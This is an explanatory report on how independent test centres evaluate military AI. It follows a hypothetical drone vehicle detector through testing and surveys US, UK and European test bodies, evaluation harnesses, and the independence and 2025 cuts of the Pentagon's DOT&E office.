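# Independent test centres for military AI: how they are organised, how they test, and what their results establish

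## Why military AI is tested, and the terms used

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. Armed forces do this with aircraft, missiles and radios before troops depend on them. They now have to do it with artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI software finds targets in camera images, steers uncrewed vehicles and advises commanders. Some of this work is done by test centres, which are organisations with their own staff, data, simulators or ranges that test military AI for someone other than its maker.

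In 1951 the US Air Force founded a central organisation for testing, the Air Force Test Center, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). An error in AI software can be harder to notice than a crash. The study's committee describes, for example, a model that mislabels an object in an image because its training data contained no such object. The wrong label may then influence a decision about what to attack.

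### A drone from laboratory to unit

In a hypothetical case, an army wants a small reconnaissance drone for its scout platoons. The drone carries a camera and a detector, which is AI software that draws a box around each vehicle in the image and labels it as a car, a truck or an armoured vehicle. A soldier on the ground watches the boxes and reports what is on the road. The drone has no weapon, but its errors can still kill people, because artillery may fire on a position that the soldier reports.

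Before anyone can test the drone, the army has to say where and when it will fly. The mission envelope is the stated range of conditions within which the system should work. For this drone, it might be daylight, heights of 100 to 500 metres, dry weather or light rain, and temperate farmland without snow. The operational profile describes how often each condition will occur in use. Two armies could write the same envelope but have different profiles. If one flies mostly over open fields at noon and the other mostly along tree lines late in the afternoon, a detector that does badly in long shadows would work well for the first army but not for the second.

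Coverage is the share of the relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include. A hundred flights over the same field at noon give very little coverage. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes this from "code coverage", which is how much of a program's source code runs during a test. A test could run every line of the drone's software without a wet road ever appearing in the camera's view.

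To build the detector, the developer collects thousands of images, marks the vehicles in them and trains the model on most of the images. It keeps some back, typically 10 to 30 per cent, to test the trained model, because a high score on the training images may show only that the model has fitted itself to those images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI in the US forces, also requires testers to have an independent set that shares no item with the developer's sets. Such data, which the developer has never seen, are called held-out data.

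Developmental testing is done during design to find faults and check the system against its specification. It usually starts in simulation and becomes more realistic in stages. In an example from the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the model runs first in a purely digital simulation, then with real hardware connected to the simulation, then in a prototype and finally in a pre-production system. Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones did not. Engineers might have to compress a vehicle detector to fit a drone's small processor, and then find that the compressed version misses distant vehicles.

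Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" in a different sense, to mean the images that guide training.) A system can pass verification and fail validation. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may become so frequent that troops cannot use the device. The drone's developer could make the same mistake by maximising the share of vehicles found, and end up with a system that also draws boxes around barns and haystacks. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A military customer therefore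 needs mission-specific validation, which means showing that a system does a particular military task well enough under the conditions of that task.

A red team is a group that plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail. Against the drone, it might drape nets over trucks, set out decoys or paint patterns on a roof. Deceiving the AI in this way is called evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by tampering with the data the developer uses to train or test the system.

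The drone then goes to soldiers for operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it can do its mission. The scouts are tired, the radio link drops out, and the faults that appear may have little to do with recognising vehicles. For example, the soldiers might stop looking at the boxes after the tenth false alarm. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers therefore examine the people as well as the software, including whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react.

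The National Academies report that developmental and operational testing of aircraft were traditionally separate phases, and that a system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. Their committee found no such clear line for AI. Developers retrain a model whenever conditions change, so both kinds of testing continue after the unit has received the drone. It therefore matters which version the testers examined. The "system under test" is that exact version and its configuration, for example the third version of the detector with the standard daylight camera.

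### Why learned systems strain ordinary testing

Aircraft testers measured behaviour at chosen points rather than in every possible state, and inferred the rest. This worked because behaviour inside the performance envelope changes smoothly and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense argues that no comparable theory indicates where the abrupt changes lie in learned systems. Its AI guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, while its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* makes the milder claim that such testing is very challenging. The underlying difficulty in both is that results at the tested points support only weak inferences about the points in between.

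Part of the trouble is that nobody can write down what a vehicle looks like. In conventional software, a programmer writes rules that a tester can check. A detector has no such rules because it learns patterns from training images, and a computer-vision model may hold hundreds of millions of numerical parameters that have no plain meaning individually. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that might stop for anything in a certain shade of red, because that shade was enough to identify the stop signs in training. The drone's detector could have a similar flaw. If nearly all the vehicles in its training images were on roads, it may depend on the road to recognise a vehicle and fail to draw a box around a tank in a meadow.

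Stricter requirements do not solve this problem. The same guidebook describes systems engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while picking up a tool. They may write so much detail that the requirements conflict, since an arm that must not touch objects cannot grasp the tool. Or they may remove everything that seems untestable and leave the designer with a goal too general to guide the design.

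Unfamiliar conditions are another source of failure. The National Academies committee says that models in use are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. Such failures tend to come in clusters. If the detector misses one truck under frost, it will probably miss the rest of the column, because the same conditions affect the other trucks. An overall score hides poor performance in particular conditions. A detector that finds 99 of every 100 vehicles in clear air and 40 of every 100 in fog will still score about 95 per cent if only 7 in every 100 test vehicles are in fog.

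Learned models can also fail in familiar conditions. Some are brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. The Department of Defense notes that unacceptable performance can therefore occur at scattered points throughout the range of conditions, not only at its edges. Testers commonly choose a spread of test points and estimate what happens between them, which tends to make brittle models look more predictable than they are. The department advises studying average and worst-case performance separately, and using red-team methods for the worst case, with each result guiding the choice of the next test. It presents its guidance as the current consensus of testers. Testers still have to measure how brittle a particular detector is.

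The Department of Defense estimates in its autonomy guidebook that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and the behaviour of friendly forces can combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers can only sample these, which adds statistical problems.

Frequent updates add to the testing work. Each time the developer retrains the detector on new images, testers have a new system to test, which may perform better on snow but worse on sand. Even a second training run on the same images can yield a different model. Testers therefore repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has become worse, which is called regression testing. For systems with mission-critical or safety-critical roles, the National Academies committee agreed with Pentagon testers that every substantive update needs an operational test before it reaches the field, possibly a short one in simulation. Tools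 have made some of this testing faster. In work on Project Maven, a US programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery, one company cut the time for evaluating models from months to hours. But the committee found that these tools checked a model's accuracy in isolation and did not yet test the whole system around it.

Some systems would keep learning while in use. The European Defence Agency's *Test, Validation, and Verification* gives this as the reason that covering all possible scenarios becomes unfeasible for autonomous systems. The argument has limited force for now, because the Department of Defense describes the problems of learning in use as not yet widespread, and the drone's detector stays fixed between updates. Generative AI, the technology behind most AI agents, is a larger gap because the Department of Defense's manual does not yet apply to it.

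Finally, an enemy chooses many of the conditions and, unlike fog, can exploit the detector's weaknesses. An opponent who discovers that netting hides trucks from the drone will put netting on every truck, and a condition that was rare in the tests becomes the usual one. This changes the operational profile, so a failure rate from last year's trials may no longer be a good guide to performance. Testers also have few examples, because large and representative data on combat against a foreign adversary are hard to obtain.

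### Measuring, judging and deciding

The Department of Defense divides test and evaluation (T&E) into testing, which produces measurements, and evaluation, which produces assessments. Suppose the test centre flies forty sorties with the drone and records that the detector marked 412 of the 450 vehicles present and also put boxes around 63 objects that were not vehicles. These are test results. An evaluator then finds that 30 of the 38 missed vehicles stood under trees, and concludes that the drone is not good enough if the platoon's task is to watch a forest road, even though the detector found most of the vehicles overall.

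Learned systems add to the evaluator's work. The Department of Defense points out that an evaluation now has to apply beyond the test conditions, and even beyond the version of the model that was tested. More of the conclusion therefore rests on judgement, and the evaluator has to say clearly which parts go beyond what was measured.

In US procurement, a milestone decision authority, rather than the tester or evaluator, decides whether soldiers get the drone. This official approves a programme's move to its next stage. The Department of Defense's manual separates these roles. For example, in some programmes the under secretary for research and engineering independently analyses the test data and advises the decision authority. The authority must also consider cost, urgency and the troops' current equipment. It might send the drone back, approve it only for open country, or accept its weakness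 under trees because the scouts currently have only binoculars.

### The three parts of an assurance case

Evaluators can use an assurance case to set out their reasoning for the decision authority. It consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects the two. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

For the drone, the claim might be that version three of the detector lets a scout platoon reliably watch a road in daylight over temperate farmland. That is too broad to test directly, so the evaluator divides it into smaller claims: that the detector finds vehicles in images of such farmland, that the camera delivers usable images at the planned heights, that soldiers respond sensibly to the boxes the detector draws, and that an enemy cannot easily hide from the drone with materials at hand.

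The evidence consists of scores on held-out images, records of test flights, the red team's report and the results of the trial with soldiers. The argument has to include a reason to expect the detector to perform about as well on next month's mission, because the evidence alone doesn't prove that it will. One such reason would be that the test flights used the same camera at the same heights over similar farmland.

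A case can fail at this link even when every measurement is correct. If the flights took place in July and the platoon deploys in November, the fields will be bare and the sun low, so the test conditions will no longer resemble those of the deployment. The Department of Defense asks people who build a case to write down and answer such "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might not hold. Here the evaluator could ask for more flights in November or limit the claim to summer.

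A full case, however, takes time and people, and it can become hard to manage for a complex system. The department also concedes that it is difficult to judge how much confidence the whole case deserves. The case also needs updating when the software changes. Once the developer releases version four of the detector and the platoon starts flying it, all the evidence comes from an earlier version, and someone has to show why the old results still apply or run the tests again.

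## Who runs the test centres and what a system goes through there

Repeating those tests takes ranges, data and trained staff, and governments organise this work in different ways. The US armed forces own large ranges and employ their own testers. The UK Ministry of Defence compares AI models on a software platform it developed with a contractor. The European Defence Agency, which works for EU member states, relies on national test centres and training areas. These examples are not a full list of the world's facilities. Some sites that officials call test centres are mainly places to fly drones, and some of the AI projects are still plans.

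### Ranges in the United States

A range is an area of land, sea or airspace with instruments that record what happens in a trial. For the reconnaissance drone, a range would provide cleared airspace and vehicles to find, each fitted with a position tracker. Testers could then compare the detector's boxes with the vehicles' tracked positions, which they call ground truth.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reviews whether US ranges are adequate. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists many shortages, including too little airspace on open-air ranges for current long-range systems and too few surrogates, which are stand-ins for enemy equipment. For example, the office wants movable dummy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys to imitate enemy air defences. A vehicle detector needs similar targets, because finding the army's own trucks on a range is weak evidence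 that it can find an enemy's.

DOT&E recommends investing in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where a system's real software or hardware runs in simulated surroundings. It also warns that rival states develop weapons faster than the US Defense Department develops validated models of them. In recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships, testers had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

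Staff are another constraint, because measuring the performance and risk of AI takes people who know software integration and data analysis. DOT&E plans to study the gaps in expertise after recent cuts to the test workforce. As the office responsible for test resources, it has a reason to emphasise shortages, but these gaps do matter for AI in particular. Instruments on a range can record that a drone missed a truck, but working out why takes analysts and, ideally, a way to repeat the flight in simulation.

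Test ranges can rank whole products quickly. From February 2026, soldiers and officials at Fort Benning in Georgia scored drones from more than two dozen makers in a series of mission scenarios, as UAS Vision reported in *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program*. The British firm Skycutter won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up, and received delivery orders. The score covered the airframe, radio, controls and software together, so the trial did not test the AI separately. A drone with a mediocre detector and an excellent radio could beat one with the opposite strengths.

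The Pentagon has also turned to companies for AI testing. In 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center invited offers for testing services under agreements with a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, has since urged the department to replace ad hoc and vendor-led evaluations with tests it leads itself.

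### The evaluation harness that the Pentagon wants

An evaluation harness is software that connects to an AI model, gives it tasks, and records and scores its answers. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office based in Silicon Valley, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose one for a project named MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026), the agencies wanted a harness that could assess any vendor's system and serve many programmes.

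The request describes a harness with five main parts. If the drone's detector went through it, the model interface would pass images to the detector and collect its boxes. The execution engine would run the tests in order, the scoring system would compare the boxes with the correct answers, and the reporting layer would present the results. A monitoring component would automatically evaluate each new version of the detector. The agencies wanted the harness to work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks.

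The harness also needs benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes the method vendors had to supply. Vendors would identify the capabilities that matter for a mission, break these into measurable tasks and use open models to establish a typical score. The benchmarks would have to separate good systems from mediocre ones. If every detector scores 98 per cent on clear daytime images, those images don't help a buyer choose between them. The benchmarks would also have to resist gaming, for example by a developer who obtains the test images and trains on them.

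The agencies wanted to find out whether teams of humans and AI achieve better mission outcomes than either does alone, according to a requirement quoted by Michael Peck in Military Times. Suppose scouts watching an hour of drone video find 70 of 100 vehicles, the detector alone finds 80, and scouts using the detector find 76. The detector has helped the scouts, but the team still finds fewer vehicles than the detector alone, perhaps because the scouts dismiss some of its correct detections. Testing the detector by itself would not reveal this shortfall.

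Under other requirements, the harness should simulate weak or broken networks in a repeatable way and run automated attacks, including prompts that try to make a model misbehave. Such prompts mainly threaten language models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a separate programme, SABER, for red-team assessments of AI-enabled ground and air vehicles.

Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the request appeared. The request is good evidence of what the government lacked, but it does not show that a working harness exists. Even with a finished harness, much of the testing would still have to take place at the ranges, because software that replays stored images and interrupts a simulated network cannot show how a particular camera behaves on a particular airframe in gusting wind.

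### The UK's AI Model Arena

The UK uses a narrower version of this idea, the AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers test their models on military tasks. The Defence AI Centre, a unit of the Ministry of Defence, developed it with the British AI company Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government-backed investor. The ministry announced the platform in *Launching the AI Model Arena* in November 2025. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates its opening to March 2026.

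Every supplier in a competition receives the same problem, and the platform automatically assesses their models against the same criteria, according to DSEI's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025). The ministry groups the assessments under performance, reliability, robustness and security. For the drone's detector, performance might mean the share of vehicles found, and reliability might mean consistent results from one run to the next. Robustness could mean how little the results worsen in fog, and security how hard the model is for an attacker to deceive. The ministry expects to assess up to 100 models at once. The Arena grew out of work with the Royal Navy, in which the ministry first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers.

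The ministry describes the Arena as a way to select models for further work, ahead of more comprehensive testing before deployment. It also says that automated evaluation will ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive reviews, which is hard to reconcile with this limited role. The first claim is easier to support. Automated scoring can show which detector finds more vehicles in a set of images, so a high score is a reason to test a model further, but the scoring cannot show whether a tired scout will notice the vehicles a detector marks.

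The September 2026 competition closely resembles the drone example. In its *UK4 Notice*, the UK Ministry of Defence asked for computer-vision models that detect military objects from autonomous drones over land, as part of a drone swarm. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a listing on a procurement site, puts the competition's value at £2.5 million. Suppliers could attend a briefing on the dataset and evaluation method on 9 September. The first stage, in which models compete on the task, was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. In the second, from 14 to 30 October, the remaining suppliers would work with military users on increasingly representative data. A third stage is due in early 2027.

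The ministry eliminates suppliers before it introduces the more representative data, so a model that would have coped well with real exercise footage could lose in the first stage. Starting with a simpler dataset makes it feasible to compare many suppliers, but the first ranking deserves less weight than the later ones. The ministry has published the timetable and the method, which show that a real engagement is under way but not how well any model performs.

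It is also unclear whether the ministry owns the Arena. Advai (2025) describes it as Advai's own platform, which the company uses for the ministry's work. NSSIF, one of the platform's partners, invests in companies that might want to sell to the armed forces. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office announced an NSSIF investment in the defence AI firm Agon in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). If Agon entered an Arena competition, NSSIF would have a financial interest in one of the competitors.

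### The UK's test strategy and its ranges

The Arena handles an early stage of testing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, whose current text dates from January 2026, sets out the ministry's wider plan, Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE). The reform began in 2020 with a programme to modernise testing, which the ministry wants to complete by 2030, according to *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation*, a call for proposals from the Defence and Security Accelerator, the ministry's innovation arm.

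FATE is based on the ministry's assessment that realistic live testing in the UK of increasingly capable and adaptive systems is neither practical nor affordable. Satellites can observe outdoor trials, and British ranges cannot easily reproduce the jamming and crowded radio spectrum of a war. Neither live trials nor isolated simulations can usefully represent an advanced enemy's systems. Software may also need updates within minutes or hours, but tests take much longer to arrange.

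The ministry's answer is to combine simulation, ranges and data from systems in the field. For the drone, engineers might simulate thousands of flights, check a few dozen of them on a range and then collect recordings from an army exercise. They could use the recordings to find and correct errors in the simulation before the next round. But the ministry says that its ranges are currently often isolated, physically and digitally, and lack the equipment to capture and share data easily for checking simulations.

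Under FATE, the ministry also wants testers to help improve a system throughout its life, instead of only checking at the end whether it meets a standard. Early involvement would let testers find a weakness while it is still cheap to fix. But testers who have spent a year improving a detector may judge it less severely. The ministry still regards assurance as an important use of testing, but says that assurance increasingly need not be a separate stage that a system must pass.

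Much of FATE is still only planned, but some funding has followed. The Defence and Security Accelerator offered £1 million for projects due to finish by the end of March 2027. Part of the money was for equipment that can be taken to a system in the field, because British and foreign test facilities are often full. Earlier rounds had paid for mobile trial vehicles, an independent device that can end a drone's flight before it leaves the test area, and a platform for efficiently revalidating AI components when their context changes. Such a platform might let testers recheck the drone's detector before it moves from farmland to coast, without repeating the whole test programme.

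Another new British facility, the Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, is a drone test centre, not an AI test centre. The government opened it in June 2026, and it occupies 545,000 square feet. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*, presents it as a place to develop and test drones, support small firms and promote exports, and mentions AI mainly as something the centre will help the country adopt. Swindon Borough Council, in *Swindon cements reputation as UK's autonomous systems powerhouse*, describes an indoor site for testing, development and certification, four times the size of NATO's tactical drone centre in Latvia. A large hall is useful for checking radios and flight controls in any weather. Testing the vehicle detector would also require held-out images and analysts who can examine a model, and the centre's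 size doesn't show whether it has them.

### European networks and trial campaigns

The European Defence Agency coordinates test centres from its member states through a network called the Defence Test and Evaluation Base. The agency says the centres could help develop common procedures for testing autonomous systems and certify similar equipment across countries, but this is still an aim. Certification criteria differ between countries, which makes it difficult to win approval in several of them. If Portugal accepted the drone after tests over dry hills, Finland might have good reason to ask for new tests in snow, but the army might also have to repeat work simply because the two countries use different procedures.

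The agency also runs trials itself. BraveTech EU, an initiative that the European Commission and Ukraine launched in July 2025, has a total budget of €100 million (The Brussels Times, *EU and Ukraine sharpen defence tools in €35m tech innovation push*, 2026). The Commission leads the first phase, and BRAVE1, a Ukrainian defence technology cluster, contributes battlefield experience. For the second phase, which runs until the end of 2028, the Commission assigned the agency €35 million of EU money (European Commission, 2026).

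According to the European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU*, companies first attend a five-day event, where they refine their product with military users and present it to a committee. Three winners from each event enter the second phase. Six teams take part in the first field campaign, four continue to another with €300,000 each, and two final winners receive €500,000 each. The agency says that each winner of a five-day event gets €120,000, but *BraveTech EU DefTech Forges*, from the organiser Starburst, says that the three winners share that sum.

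The European Defence Agency announced the first six companies in July 2026, in *EDA will work with the first group of innovators under BraveTech EU* (2026). Their products are mostly hardware and include drone swarms, an autonomous system for complex surroundings at low altitude, a rocket launcher, ammunition, a ground vehicle and a radio network. The scenarios include reconnaissance with several drones and keeping a connection while organisers deliberately degrade it. The agency is testing complete products, some of which contain AI, rather than AI models on their own.

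The first campaign was due to run in Portugal from 28 September to 13 October, alongside trials of loitering munitions, which are attack drones that search for a target before striking. The European Defence Agency's *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026) places those trials at the Santa Margarida training area, and the agency's *Sentinel Strike Challenge* lists the German company Helsing among the finalists. On 20 October, Euronews' *Lições da Ucrânia levam Europa a testar novas capacidades militares em Portugal* (2026) reported that Portugal had hosted ARTEX26, a three-week European exercise focused on drones and electronic warfare. The European Defence Agency had also scheduled a campaign at the Bure training area for 16 to 20 November, according to its *Switzerland to host EU OPEX campaign* (2026).

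These campaigns put equipment in front of soldiers on real terrain, which a software platform cannot do. The agency designs each campaign around the participating technologies and the host country's aims, which helps a company find out what its product can do but makes it harder to compare two products or repeat the test a year later. Running trials is also not enough on its own. According to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO's uncrewed systems development challenge?*, NATO has spent more than a decade on trials of uncrewed maritime systems and still lacks a way to turn them into capability across its members.

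The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research, has planned a more formal comparison through a technological challenge on AI for tactical awareness. Its *EDF 2026 Call Topic Descriptions* includes a preliminary evaluation plan. EU Funding Assistance, a site that reproduces EU calls, lists €30 million for participants and a separate call for the organiser. Participants therefore do not run their own evaluation. The deadline for applications was 29 September 2026, so the challenge has yet to produce evidence.

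### One engagement, from scope to retest

Suppose the army takes version three of its drone's detector to a test centre. Procedures vary, but the army, the developer and the centre first agree on the scope: which mission they are testing, which conditions count, what result would be good enough and who will see the findings. This agreement tends to become inadequate when the system's use changes. Hogan Lovells gives the fictional example of an AI tool that a defence customer buys to sort sensor data and that later contributes to a decision about tasking a drone. Similarly, artillery crews may start using the detector's coordinates even if the scope covered only whether it notices vehicles and nobody measured how accurately it locates them.

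The centre then needs access to the model. It can test a sealed copy by supplying images and recording the boxes it draws, but this makes it harder to find out why the detector fails. The centre also needs the training data to check whether its test images appeared in them and whether the developer had any images of frost. Developers may refuse to share data that are valuable or belong to someone else. Hogan Lovells advises the parties to examine early who may adapt a tool, integrate it and use its outputs. If the developer still refuses, the centre can avoid overlap by photographing new scenes after it receives the model, but it will not learn what was missing from the training data.

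Classified material also makes testing harder. The test images may reveal where the army operates, and the results may be even more sensitive, because an enemy could use a list of conditions in which the detector misses trucks to hide its own. The centre may therefore have to move the model to an isolated network, where a missing software library can stop work for days. The developer's engineers may also lack the clearance to see the images on which their model failed, so they might know that it misses one vehicle in five but not which ones. If it has the staff, the centre can produce unclassified images that trigger the same fault.

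Before the scored tests begin, the centre freezes the version of the system being tested. It records the model file, the image-processing software, the camera settings and the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the detector draws a box. Testers can check that the model file has not changed by using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. The fingerprint does not cover settings stored elsewhere, so if an engineer lowers the threshold between two flights, the detector will find more vehicles and raise more false alarms even though the model file is identical. Developers tend to find improvements halfway through a test. If the centre accepts one, it has to start again or report results from two different systems.

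Tests usually begin with stored images, which are easy to repeat, and continue with flights. Rain, a failed tracker or another unit's need for the range can disrupt a flight. Time may also be short. Since April 2026 the UK ministry has sent AI and other software through a three-month procurement route, compared with an earlier average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. A long wait for a range could use up most of those three months. The centre also needs to decide beforehand which faults make a flight invalid. Otherwise testers may discard a flight because the detector did badly and find a technical reason afterwards.

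The report should state the version, the conditions and the uncertainty along with the scores. Summaries for decision-makers commonly leave out the conditions, so that "finds 92 per cent of vehicles" loses the words "in dry weather, below 300 metres". Feedback to the developer involves a harder trade-off, because detailed examples help engineers repair the model, but every test image that the centre hands over stops being held-out data. The centre can describe the faults in general terms and keep the images, or release the images and pay for new ones.

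The developer repairs the detector and returns with version four. The centre runs its regression tests, then adds new images to check that the repair works beyond the examples in the report. This retest is often the part of the work that the contract covers least well, because the parties agreed on a price before they knew the detector would fail. Hogan Lovells notes that public procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award. If the army has not paid for a second round in advance, it may have to choose between fielding version three with its known faults and fielding a version four that no one outside the developer has tested.

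## What makes a test centre independent

An outside test is more useful than the developer's own only if the tester can report bad results without losing its funding, access or staff. Any organisation can call itself independent, so a buyer learns more from seven arrangements that anyone can look up in a law, contract or budget: who appoints the centre's head, who funds it, whom it reports to, whether it chooses its own tests, whether it has its own data and experts, how much access it gets, and whether it may publish.

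Whoever can appoint and dismiss the head of a centre can choose someone agreeable. A manager who pays for each round of tests from the reconnaissance drone programme's budget can decline to fund the round most likely to embarrass the programme. The reporting line affects what happens to a bad result. If the centre writes directly to the decision authority, a finding that the detector misses vehicles under trees may arrive within days. If the finding goes through the programme office, it may arrive late or in softer words.

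Even with a secure budget, a centre can learn too little if it depends on the developer. If the developer chooses the scenes, every test flight may take place over open fields. If the centre borrows the developer's images, it sees only the conditions that the developer photographed. Without its own analysts, it has to accept the developer's explanation of each miss. The centre also needs access to the model and the records of earlier tests, and permission to be on the range while the drone flies.

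Publication lets people outside the chain of command, such as legislators or an allied army considering the same drone, check the centre's work. Detailed results are often secret, so an unclassified summary whose wording the centre controls is more realistic than full publication.

### Five possible testers for the drone

The developer's own test team has the best access to the system. Its engineers know which images caused trouble in training and can rerun a test in an afternoon. But they work for the company that wants to sell the drone, and that company decides which results to release. Their tests help find faults, but they are weak evidence for deciding whether to buy the drone.

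The programme office, the military staff who buy and manage the drone, is on the customer's side and can write access to data into the contract. But its manager has promised a delivery date and a budget, and a failed test threatens both. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that assurance that the testing was sound must come from someone other than a system's managers or builders.

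A service test agency is the part of an army, navy or air force that runs operational tests. It is separate from the programme office and has its own testers, who know how soldiers work. But it belongs to the same service as the programme, and that service's leaders may badly want the drone being tested. LaPlante doubted that the US Air Force's test centre has the "clout" to get a fault fixed. The agency's funding may not be separate from the programme's either, since US law charges the cost of operational tests to the programme, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that reprints federal law.

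A legislature can also pass a law that sets up an office outside the services. The office usually reviews the services' test plans, watches the tests and reaches its own judgement, which a general cannot simply overrule. It still depends on the services to run the tests, and on whoever sets its budget.

A commercial evaluator can be entirely separate from the armed forces and hire specialists at market salaries. Its other arrangements depend on the contract, which may let the customer choose the tests, control access and keep the right to publish.

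### Why Congress created an operational test office

The best-documented case is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which also reviews the adequacy of US test ranges. Congress created it in 1983 after the M16 rifle jammed in combat in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter to the defence secretary that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published.

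The Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier, had its main effect on DOT&E in 1986, when Congress made live-fire testing part of the office's job, although some accounts name the Bradley as the reason the office was created three years earlier. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for the office, recounts the dispute that came before the change. No law explicitly required the services to test weapons with live rounds, and an Air Force colonel, James Burton, struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army wanted the Bradley and also controlled how severely anyone tested it, and a statutory office is meant to remove that conflict.

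The office's legal powers cover most of the seven arrangements. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent, solely for fitness for the post. The president may dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition and can give views directly to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. The director can see any departmental record needed for the work, including data on how the services checked their simulators, and can send observers to operational tests. Every January the director reports to Congress, including a version with no restrictions on distribution. The services may comment on the draft, but late comments cannot delay the report.

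In 1993 Congress deleted a sentence under which the director reported to the secretary personally, without intervening review, according to the notes to the official text on govinfo. In 1994 it added the director's current right to communicate directly.

The director also approves the test plans for the largest programmes. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gives the thresholds as $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. The statute reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars such a programme from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first limited batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. Testing by simulation alone does not count.

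The scout drone would probably fall far below these thresholds, since the UK's competition for a similar detector is worth £2.5 million. The director can choose to add smaller programmes to the office's oversight list, and much military AI will get this kind of scrutiny only if the director does so. The law also allows the director only to advise on developmental testing, which is awkward for a detector whose developer retrains it every few months.

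The office also cannot stop a weapon from going into production. POGO notes that the defence secretary may order full production, and Congress may pay for it, whatever the director reports. This happened with the F-35 fighter, which went ahead despite reports of serious deficiencies.

### The reorganisation of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He limited it to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff, and told contracting officers to end all contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

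Hegseth also named an acting head, Carroll Quade, who had been the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. A Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, did not take office until 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. So for ten months the secretary's own choice ran the office, although by law the president and Senate should choose its head. That does not mean Quade softened any findings. The annual report Quade signed contains plenty of unfavourable ones.

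The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the reorganisation between January and June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told the auditors they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also had less of the secure workspace needed for classified material.

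A centre that relies on a contractor to hold its test data may lose access to them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, ran the archive of raw test data under contract. When work on the contract stopped, the action officers lost access for about two months. The director still had a legal right to every record, but that right was little help without the people who ran the archive.

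Military Times (2026) also reports from the audit that the office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Lower-ranking action officers took over the deputies' duties on top of their own. Expertise in electronic warfare became scarce, while new units for cyber and space recovered faster than most of the office.

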